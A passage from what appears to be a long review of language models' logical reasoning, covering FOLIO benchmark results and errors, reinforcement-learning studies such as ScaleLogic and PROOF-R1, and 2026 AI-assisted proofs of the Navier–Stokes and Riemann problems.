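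Translation also has to generalise to new material. Most sentences in these tests follow a few patterns, which a model could learn without being able to translate unfamiliar prose. Clark and Katz's three small models correctly translated only 23% of sentences with 7 to 10 predicates, compared with 66% to 74% on the older tests.

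## Gains across model generations and from reinforcement learning

Most of the results so far cover only the models available at the time. Measuring progress requires giving the same questions to successive generations of models, which researchers have rarely done with logic tests. FOLIO, the hand-written test of first-order reasoning, has one of the longer records of such repeated testing.

### FOLIO from 2022 to 2026

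*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) presents problems in natural English, unlike RuleTaker, which uses templates. Computer science students and researchers spent about 980 hours writing 487 short stories and 1,430 conclusions. For 304 stories, they took ideas from random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, a program chained valid syllogisms into abstract templates, and the writers gave each one a realistic topic. They also wrote a formula for every sentence, and a theorem prover checked that the formulas led to the intended answer (true, false or unknown).

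One story lists the six types of wild turkey and says that Tom is a wild turkey but none of the first five types, so he must be the sixth, an Ocellated wild turkey. The conclusion that Tom is an Eastern wild turkey is false, and the conclusion that Joey is a wild turkey is unknown because the story never mentions Joey. The first premise begins with "for all x", but a solver only has to apply it to Tom and rule out five types. Other stories are harder, and 28.7% of the conclusions need five or more reasoning steps.

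The table shows accuracy on FOLIO's test set. GPT-4's results come from a later version of the paper.

| Who answered | How | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3 era) | Eight solved examples | 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Eight solved examples | 58.3 |
| GPT-4 | No examples | 61.3 |
| GPT-4 | Eight solved examples | 64.2 |
| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 68.9 |
| GPT-4 | Translation and solver (Logic-LM) | 78.1 |
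| Flan-T5-Large (783 million parameters) | Fine-tuned on FOLIO | 65.9 |
| People without training in logic | | 61.8 |
| Computer science students who knew logic | | 96.0 |

Always answering "true" would score 38.5%. With the same eight examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 5.9 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Changing only the prompt made a larger difference of 8.7 points, raising GPT-4's score from 61.3% with no examples to 70.0% with a method that explores several lines of reasoning. Comparing two generations with different prompts therefore can't show how much the model improved.

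GPT-4 scored 75.4% on the Wikipedia stories but only 53.1% on the stories built from syllogisms, which usually need more premises. Fine-tuned RoBERTa did slightly better on the syllogism stories than on the Wikipedia stories, probably because it had learned the templates from the training set. Han and colleagues read GPT-4's wrong answers and found that about 65% occurred because the model could not put together a long chain of reasoning, and 25% because it made a mistake within a step.

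More recent scores are hard to compare with these. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 203 problems from FOLIO's validation set. It scored 73.9% with a chain of thought and 86.7% when it wrote code for the Z3 solver. The chain-of-thought score is five points above GPT-4's, which is within the margin of error of about six points for 203 questions. Most of the chain-of-thought errors were on false conclusions. Gemini got 27 of 61 of these right, compared with 65 of 73 true conclusions. Models tested on *QMFOL* had the same weakness.

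*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 88.9% on FOLIO for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. This model is much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Flash and is unlikely to be 15 points better at logic. The prompt gave the premises as formulas as well as in English, and the test used only a subset of FOLIO. The reported percentages are consistent with a subset of 51 problems, each attempted three times. Neither study tested a 2026 frontier model.

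### How wrong answers in a test hide progress

Another problem is that FOLIO itself contains errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of the validation set by two reviewers with training in logic. They judged 117 of 275 formulas to be wrong. Some had missing brackets, but most misstated the English. They also corrected 17 of the true, false or unknown labels, or 8.4%. A perfect reasoner would therefore score only about 92% against the original labels, so a model that scores 90% may have little room left to improve.

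The wrong reference formulas matter more in translation tasks, because a program grades the model's formula by comparing it with the reference. Brunello and colleagues scored three models against both versions.

| Model | Original formulas (%) | Corrected formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 |

The newer Gemma 4 was 2.5 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini when scored against the original formulas and 12.7 points ahead when scored against the corrected ones. Errors in the original formulas had hidden most of the difference between the two models, though some of the increase may have come from the reviewers also tidying up the list of predicates that the models had to use. About 18% of the sentences were also ambiguous, and Gemma 4 scored 82.7% on the rest.

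Ni and colleagues had also cleaned the validation set, but found label errors in only 1.5% of it. Their method probably missed some. When a theorem prover's answer differed from the label, language models edited the formulas until the prover's answer matched, so a wrong label can survive if the formulas are changed to fit it. Problems that the models could not repair, about 19% of the set, went to manual review.

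Studies also differ in which problems they use. *LINC* (2023) used the validation set because the test set was not public, and dropped 22 faulty problems, leaving 182. The validation problems and their answers have been on GitHub for years, so any recent model may have trained on them.

Older tests also stop being informative once most models do well on them, as had happened with ProofWriter by 2025. The list of models can be misleading because one model name may cover several settings. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), which follows the Claude, Gemini and GPT families across reasoning tests, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, once with extended thinking and once without.

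Reasoning can improve in ways that even an accurate final score doesn't measure. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) checked models' written steps with a theorem prover and found that reasoning models were about as accurate as general models but gave more coherent arguments.

### One set of syllogisms for several generations

*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoided many of these problems by giving new syllogisms to older and newer models at the same time. It tested a point where first-order logic and traditional logic disagree. For example, suppose all unicorns have fur and everything with fur is a mammal. In traditional logic it follows that some unicorns are mammals, because "all unicorns have fur" is taken to imply that there are unicorns. This doesn't follow in first-order logic, because if there are no unicorns, the first premise, ∀x(Unicorn(x) → Fur(x)), is true and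 the conclusion, ∃x(Unicorn(x) ∧ Mammal(x)), is false. Any situation without unicorns in which everything with fur is a mammal is therefore a countermodel.

In traditional logic, 24 forms of syllogism are valid. In first-order logic, 15 of them are valid as they stand, and the other 9 are valid only with an added premise that the things in question exist. The test contains only these 24 forms, so a model that labels every argument valid scores 62.5% by the first-order standard. The table shows accuracy by that standard on English syllogisms, and each figure is based on 2,400 arguments.

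| Model | Subject exists (%) | Subject does not exist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.0 | 89.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.5 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.0 | 64.0 |

Within a year, OpenAI's models improved from scoring slightly above a baseline that accepts every argument to scoring perfectly. The other two families did not improve steadily. Gemini 3 Pro Preview accepted 98% of the arguments about things that do not exist, including nearly all of those that are invalid in first-order logic.

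That is a consistent use of Aristotle's convention and not necessarily bad reasoning. Likewise, some of the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may reflect a change in how the models read "all". But GPT-5 also had to tell the 15 forms from the other 9 in each of 2,400 arguments, which it could not do just by choosing a convention.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Successive models differ in size, training data and much else. Turning reasoning on and off in a single model gives a cleaner comparison, because the weights stay the same and only the written reasoning changes. On *QMFOL*, GPT-5.4 scored 60.31% with reasoning off and 97.40% at high effort, so most of its skill at logic on this test depends on writing out the steps.

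Zang and colleagues found the same with Qwen3. On English syllogisms whose subjects exist, turning on the thinking mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 97.7%, the 14-billion model from 71.0% to 87.5% and the 32-billion model from 70.5% to 84.5%. Size made almost no difference without thinking, and the smallest model did best with it. Prompting a model to "think step by step" produced only part of the gain. They credit the reinforcement learning that trained the models to reason at length. They may well be right, but both modes of a model share the same training, so comparing them shows the effect of the written reasoning and not of the training that made it useful.

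The score with reasoning off may also be lower than it could be, because a developer who expects people to use the reasoning mode has little reason to make answers without it as good as possible.

### How a model learns from checkable answers

To find out what the training contributes, researchers have to do the training themselves. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* does this with ScaleLogic, a generator of logic problems, and a common form of reinforcement learning. A training step works like this:

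1. The model writes eight separate answers to each of several hundred problems, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program compares the final answers with the correct one. A match in the required format earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The program ignores the steps in between.
3. For each answer, the program subtracts the average reward of the eight and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
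4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. A limit prevents any one update from changing the probabilities too much.

Suppose that two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Each right answer counts for more because right answers are rarer. If six are right, each wrong answer counts for more, with an advantage of about −1.7 compared with 0.6 for each right one.

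If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others. This is why only a few of the training steps changed the model in Jiang and Zhai's experiment on people in a line.

### What an extra level of depth costs

Each ScaleLogic problem gives a list of facts and rules and four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows, so guessing scores 25%. The generator builds a proof for each candidate, working back from the conclusion to the facts. It then breaks three of the proofs by deleting a fact or rule or, in some versions, by inserting or removing a "not". A wrong candidate looks as well supported as the right one until the model reaches the break. The properties are random five-letter strings, so world knowledge doesn't help.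 The researchers checked 1,000 problems of each type with the Z3 solver and found no wrong labels.

They wrote problems in five logics, each of which adds something to the one before, and trained Qwen3-4B separately on each logic and depth, with its thinking mode off. They counted the training steps *T* that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems up to depth *D*. In all five logics, the results closely followed a power law:

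T ∝ D^γ

Doubling the depth multiplies the number of training steps by 2^γ, whatever the starting depth.

| Logic | Example of a rule | γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then only | If Alice is a cat, Alice is a mammal | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| With "and" | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, Alice is a mammal | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| With "not" | If Alice is a mammal, Alice is not a bird | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
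| With "or" | If Alice is a pet, Alice is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| With "for all" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The model reached depth 96 in 80 steps when the problems used only if-then rules. It needed 98 steps to reach depth 8 and 414 to reach depth 14 when they used all five ingredients. "Not" adds little difficulty because the problems contain no proofs by contradiction, so the model only has to track whether each statement is positive or negative. "Or" adds more because the model has to deal with every alternative before it can use the rule.

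The longer text of the richer problems does not explain the difference. The "for all" problems at depth 8 have fewer than 750 tokens but took more training than the if-then problems at depth 96, which have about 3,000. The extra words do not explain it either, since the exponent hardly changed when the researchers padded the if-then rules with empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False".

The number of training steps understates how much more computation deeper problems require, because the model also writes longer answers to them. Measured in computation, γ for the richest logic is 3.12, so doubling the depth requires about 8.7 times as much computation.

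Predictions for larger depths depend heavily on whether the steps grow as a power law or exponentially. For the richest logic, going from depth 14 to depth 28 would take 6.1 times as many steps under the paper's power law, but about 86 times as many under its alternative exponential fit. The power law fits better, but it rests on six depths between 4 and 14, a short range from which to predict much larger depths. The pattern held for Qwen3-8B, with slightly lower exponents. Three of the logics also gave power laws in the same order for a small model from another company, Mistral.

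Even the most expressive of the five logics is well short of full first-order logic. It includes properties of people but not relations between them, and it has no "there exists". Each problem mentions at most two people, so a program could replace each "for all" rule with two ordinary rules, one for each person. The problems are also small compared with PROLONG's, with at most 56 rules at depth 14, while the median PROLONG program of depth 16 has 666.

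### Past the depths used in training

The researchers then took the models trained on the richest logic and tested them on deeper problems than they had been trained on, allowing longer answers so that the models would not run out of room. Training on deeper problems always helped, but accuracy still fell as the test problems got deeper. The two models with the deepest training, up to depths 12 and 14, were close to guessing at about three times those depths.

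Within that limit, the small model compared well with much larger ones that had no special training. At depth 28 it got 40% right. Of the six larger models, only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, matched that. GPT-4o was near chance by depth 8. Each larger model was tested on only 30 problems at each depth, so the margin of error is more than 15 points and the exact ranking is uncertain.

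The training also improved results outside logic. On eight tests of mathematics and science, the model's average rose 10.66 points, from 49.39% to 60.05%, after training to depth 14 in the richest logic. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, it rose from 21.7% to 43.8%. Training on if-then rules alone never added more than 2.6 points. After about 100 training steps in each logic, the gain was 2.3 points for if-then rules and 6.3 for the richest logic, so the kind of problem mattered as well as the amount of training.

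Three other kinds of training on the same problems failed to produce this gain. Giving out rewards at random lowered the average slightly, and rewarding only the correct format left it unchanged. The model fine-tuned on correct written proofs scored 97.3% on new ScaleLogic problems, better than the 90.3% from reinforcement learning, but its average on the eight other tests fell by half, to 24.1%. GPT-4o-mini showed a somewhat similar pattern after its fine-tuning on syllogisms.

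Reinforcement learning also lengthened the model's answers to the logic problems, from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 in the run that reached depth 8. In one example, about how many values of *k* give an equation exactly one solution, the original model found two candidates and stopped. The trained model's answer noted that two seemed too few, looked for a second case and found 500 more values. Habits such as checking for missed cases are useful in most subjects, which would explain why practice with nonsense words helps with mathematics.

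### Dividing practice between depth and distraction

ScaleLogic varies the depth of a proof and its rules but adds few distractors. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed amount of training between long chains of reasoning and problems with many distractors. They trained a small model (107 million parameters) from scratch, so they knew all of its training data. The problems are stories about people and objects. In a deduction problem, the model might have to follow a red ball from its first owner through a series of exchanges and say who has it at the end. More complex stories have more people and other objects changing hands at the same time.

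The initial training covered only short chains in simple stories. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 220,000 further tasks, distributed in 15 different ways, and tested each resulting model on 60 combinations of depth and complexity. Practice that covered both depth and complexity gave broader gains than practice that extended only one of them. Extending only depth improved deduction more than extending only complexity.

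Working backwards to recover a missing event from what happened before and after it was harder to learn than deduction. Training on one range of these problems brought almost no improvement outside that range and sometimes made the model worse there. For deduction, the gains outside the training range were 50% to 70% of those inside it.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether to start with easy problems. With ScaleLogic's "and" rules, γ was 1.33 when training began with shallow problems and gradually added deeper ones, 1.70 when it mixed all depths from the start, and 2.36 when it used only the deepest. Zhu and colleagues found that mixing all difficulty levels from the start worked better than moving from easy to hard in three stages, and that six stages worked worse than three.

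The schedules differed, however. ScaleLogic kept the easy problems in training and added harder ones only when the model got 70% right. Zhu and colleagues replaced each block of problems with the next after a fixed amount of practice, so the model could forget the earlier ones. They also scored it on the whole range of problems, so any forgetting would lower its score. The results are compatible with the view that harder problems should be added gradually while the model keeps practising the easy ones.

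### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Rewarding a model for its final answer also rewards any bad reasoning that happened to reach it. PROOF-R1, the training method in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, checks each step. The model has to write every step in a fixed form that names the premises it uses, the rule it applies and the conclusion. A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from those premises, and later steps can use the conclusion only if it does.

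A step scores 0 if it breaks the format, 0.1 if its conclusion does not follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the model named the wrong rule or made no real progress, and 1 if everything is right. The program also traces the final answer back to the steps that support it, and only those steps get a share of the credit for a correct answer. Valid steps that do not contribute to the answer get no share, which addresses the weakness that Saparov and He found in GPT-3's proofs.

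Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that did not check the steps, using the hard problems of ProverQA, a set of generated first-order problems. For Qwen3-8B, the checks raised the share of correct answers only from 90.3% to 92.6%, but they raised the share of steps that passed every check from 57.7% to 90.2%.

The improvement carried over to FOLIO, where some problems need quantifier rules that the training had not included. Accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 90.8%, which would be three more correct answers out of 153 if the subset had 51 problems. The share of steps that followed from the premises they cited rose from 64.5% to 82.6%. Qwen3-8B's earlier training must have included quantifiers, so this is evidence that the habit of justifying steps transfers to other rules, and weaker evidence that the model learned new rules.

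PROOF-R1 needs formulas for all the premises, so it suits generated problems better than ordinary text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weak model, still did poorly with it, reaching 44.9% on the hard problems, and only 19.4% of its steps passed every check.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Sceptics argue that it only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. They have good reason to think so, because the model can learn from a correct answer only after writing one itself.

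A single score can't show whether training gave a model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts before training and 60% after. Even before training, it had a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Researchers therefore compare pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@128, it has probably made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

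Zhu and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, pass@128 rose about as much as pass@1 for deduction but very little for analogies, where pass@1 rose a lot. They counted an answer only if the whole chain of reasoning was also right, so lucky guesses can hardly explain the gains in deduction. However, their reward also depended mostly on the chain of reasoning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards only the answer. Their model, with 107 million parameters, may also have had more left to learn than a large one.

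ScaleLogic's results support the same conclusion for a larger model. On the six mathematics tests, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 47.4% to 59.2% after the deepest training. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose nearly as much, from 63.9% to 74.5%. If the training had only made the model more reliable, the second figure should have risen much less. The two science tests are less useful here because they are multiple-choice, and eight guesses will often include the right answer. ScaleLogic's own problems have the same limitation, since eight random guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time.

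Eight attempts are too few to rule out the sceptical view, since the original model might catch up if given a hundred. Qwen3-4B also started training with its thinking mode off, so it may have partly learned to reason at length, which it could already do with that mode on. A much stricter test would compare the trained model with the original in thinking mode, giving both many attempts at each problem.

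For long proofs, the distinction between reliability and ability becomes less clear. By the compounding-error formula, a model that gets 90% of steps right will complete a 200-step proof less than once in a billion attempts. If training raises that to 99%, it will succeed about 13% of the time. The model may have learned no new rule of logic, but it can now find proofs that it had almost no chance of finding before, even with many attempts.

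## Proofs of open problems alongside failures on easy ones

In 2026, language models found proofs of several famous open math problems while still making mistakes on questions that most people find easy. No model could have trained on a finished proof of an open problem, but its training data may have included the methods and partial results behind the proof, and how much these contributed varies by problem.

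### Flows that become infinitely fast

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that an internal model had proved that blowup is possible.

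The official problem can be settled by proving any one of four claims. Claim A is roughly that for every smooth starting flow with no outside force, there is a solution that stays smooth forever. Claim C is that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, there is no such solution. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved C and a version of it for flows that repeat in space. C does not contradict A, because A covers only fluids with no outside force. On November 20, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, released a proof that a flow can blow up without any force. One such flow is enough to refute A, just as one countermodel is enough to refute an inference, but the hard part is proving that the flow blows up.

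Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the September proof. They finished 88 hours after the first agent started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes these figures from OpenAI. The same effort covered every open Millennium problem and a few others, and more than half of its 300 billion tokens went into problems other than Navier–Stokes. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, stayed open until November.

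Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a promising strategy for building a flow in stages, which Tao (2026) outlines. Each stage adds a small, rapidly varying correction to the existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify the correction exponentially until it dominates, and the next stage begins. Alpöge and Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, used this strategy to prove blowup under a smooth force for several related equations, though not for Navier–Stokes itself. Their November proof followed another route that experts had expected to work. They computed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

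### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on these problems for almost a year, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI started its own effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions and reports getting no answer.

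OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company said that de-identified data from the sessions was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports a firmer statement that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the training data did not include the August breakthrough, but it could still have included earlier drafts.

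The dispute is therefore about how new the method was to the model. On either account, the model is very unlikely to have recalled a finished proof, because the results Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved by then were about other equations. A rumour can also help even if it contains no mathematics, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth a large search.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

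The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. The zeros of this function, the inputs at which it equals 0, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There is a well-understood series of "trivial" zeros, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½:

∀s((Zero(s) ∧ ¬Trivial(s)) → RealPartHalf(s))

The form is no more complicated than "every musician who is not shy is patient". All the difficulty is in what the predicates mean.

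Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a known bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

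The proof came from a collaboration over months. Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments that had worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas that Alpöge did not know well. After a first look, Tao judged that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. It therefore depends heavily on existing literature as well as on new ideas.

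Alpöge published no readable paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by four criteria, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on November 12:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People had already written this statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes.
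2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. Without this step, code that quietly redefined "zero" could prove something trivial.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, accepted it, and so did several independent checkers.

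*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that found the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding of the proof lags behind its verification. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. The original was more than 200 times as long, so the original's length is a poor measure of how much deduction the result needs.

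Lean checks only the formal proof. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof OpenAI published for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, but readers can't rely on the Lean check to confirm the steps of the written proof.

### How Lean's logic relates to first-order logic

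Lean uses a richer logic than first-order logic. In first-order logic, "for all" ranges only over the objects in the domain, while in Lean it can also range over properties, functions and whole kinds of object. An example is mathematical induction, the principle that for every property P of the natural numbers, if 0 has P, and n + 1 has P whenever n does, then every natural number has P. Lean can express this in one sentence, but first-order arithmetic needs a separate axiom for each property that its formulas can define.

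The basic steps are still much the same. The argument about Ana replaced x with "ana" and used modus ponens. Lean has both rules and treats them as one operation, applying a function to an argument. The standard axioms of set theory are also first-order sentences, and two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept an invalid proof. So in principle there is also a first-order derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from axioms about sets, though nobody has written it out.

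A long Lean proof is thus good evidence that a model working with a checker can produce valid deductions with quantifiers, in combinations that no one had used before. It is weaker evidence about the model alone, because conventional programs inside Lean fill in many routine steps and Lean reports errors, which lets the model try again. To have an even chance of writing the 76,000-line version without a mistake, a model would have to get fewer than one line in 110,000 wrong. With error reports, it can be far less accurate and still finish. In PROLONG, models had no such help and had to give one answer about a proof that might have thousands of goals.

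### Problems that did not make headlines

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 gives a better idea of how often models fail than famous successes do, because OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). An unreleased model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) puts the number at 372 problems, while Torres, summarising Quanta Magazine, gives 377 results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error.

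Three out of 722 is a small share, but after one day of reading it is only a minimum. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Buzzard's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and in mid-November many of the results had still not gone through the strictest checks. The problems also varied widely in difficulty, and "progress" can mean much less than a solution.

The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, tests models under more controlled conditions. For its second round, in June 2026, it collected ten research problems, admitted only publicly available models and paid experts to grade the answers. A proof passed if a journal would accept it after small corrections. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the problems, and that a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University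 built around the same model solved six or seven. When that model stopped making progress, it could query others, including Claude and Gemini.

The models were good at finding obscure references and at trying well-known techniques for as long as it took. In one case, a model completed an approach that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. The models also produced many bad answers, and graders spent two days sorting through the results.

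The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to identify which problems suit models best. In August 2026, nearly all the most famous problems they had solved involved counterexamples, as Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observes. Gowers also argues that it is not obvious what counts as a counterexample. One theorem of Ivan Vinogradov is that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. With n ranging over odd numbers, its form is:

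∃N∀n(n ≥ N → SumOfThreePrimes(n))

Formally, finding this N refutes the claim that there are exceptions beyond every N. Yet nobody would call the theorem a counterexample, because all the difficulty is in proving something about an arbitrary n. Classifying a problem therefore depends on which variable makes it difficult, as well as on the order of the quantifiers.

Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations fits Gowers's pattern because the task is to find one flow that develops a singularity. The Riemann hypothesis does not fit, because the proof covers every nontrivial zero, whereas a counterexample would have been a single zero off the critical line. Gowers had expected the August assessment to become outdated quickly.

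### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents 544 short prompts that most people can answer, arranged in families of four closely related questions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

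Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and with repeated attempts they succeeded at least once on every family. When a family counted only if every attempt succeeded, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was much larger for the weakest models, reaching 80 percentage points.

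These scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam also measures vision more than logic. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. If the same share held for the five best models, their other mistakes would make up less than 1% of their answers. Only 8 of the 136 families test the skill closest to formal logic, which is manipulating symbols by rule regardless of their meaning.

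The exam therefore provides little direct evidence about first-order logic, but it clearly measures the difference between being able to do a task and doing it every time. The same difference had appeared in other forms in earlier logic tests, such as ProofGrid.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model can solve very hard problems and still be unreliable on easy ones because it needs only one successful attempt to solve a hard problem, while reliability requires it to succeed repeatedly. If attempts are independent and a model solves a hard problem in 5% of them, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If it answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, its chance of answering correctly four times in a row is only 66% (0.9⁴).

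The first figure is useful only if someone can recognise the success. A hundred attempts at a 5% success rate produce about 5 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, which may look equally convincing. First Proof needed experts to tell them apart. A proof checker does this automatically, so a wrong attempt in Lean uses computing time but does not lead anyone to accept a false theorem. No comparable program exists for the coffee mugs, so the user has to rely on the first answer or count the mugs.

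A checker helps even more when a proof has separate parts. If a proof needs ten lemmas (intermediate results) and the model proves each one in 5% of attempts, it would get all ten right in the same attempt about once in ten trillion tries. If a checker tests each lemma separately and keeps the ones that pass, the model needs about 20 attempts per lemma, or 200 in all. This probably explains much of how models that make mistakes fairly often can finish proofs with many thousands of steps. A checker gives little guidance on which lemmas to choose.

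Attempts are rarely independent, however. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the model has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. It would then solve about 50% of them with 100 attempts at each, not 99.4%. If it always solved 5% of the problems and never solved the others, more attempts would not help.

Lin and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on logic-grid puzzles can be used to test the assumption. On puzzles with between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ possible arrangements, GPT-4o scored 2.5% in the main test. If it had an independent 2.5% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in 128 attempts. It actually solved 49%. Repeated attempts helped a lot, but about half the puzzles were much harder for GPT-4o than the average suggests. For the same reason, the 9% success rate in OpenAI's October release doesn't mean that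 ten or twenty more prompts per problem would solve most of the 4,000.

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes were not independent either. They exchanged millions of messages, so one agent could build on another's partial result or avoid an approach that had already failed. Mistakes could also spread through these messages, which makes an outside check more important.

On easy questions, dependence between repeated attempts can make a model look more reliable. If a model answers 90% of prompts correctly every time and fails the other 10% every time, it has a 90% chance of answering a randomly chosen prompt correctly four times in a row, compared with 66% if the attempts were independent. Altered versions of famous puzzles may cause such consistent failures, because their familiar wording can mislead a model on every attempt.

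Humanity's First Exam is compatible with some clustering of this kind, depending on how many answers each family requires. If each of a family's four prompts is answered once, models with single-attempt scores of 96% to 98% would get the whole family right 85% to 92% of the time if errors were independent, which is close to the actual results. If each prompt is answered four times, for sixteen answers in all, that figure falls to between 52% and 72%. The models did much better than that, so in this case their errors must have clustered on particular prompts or families.
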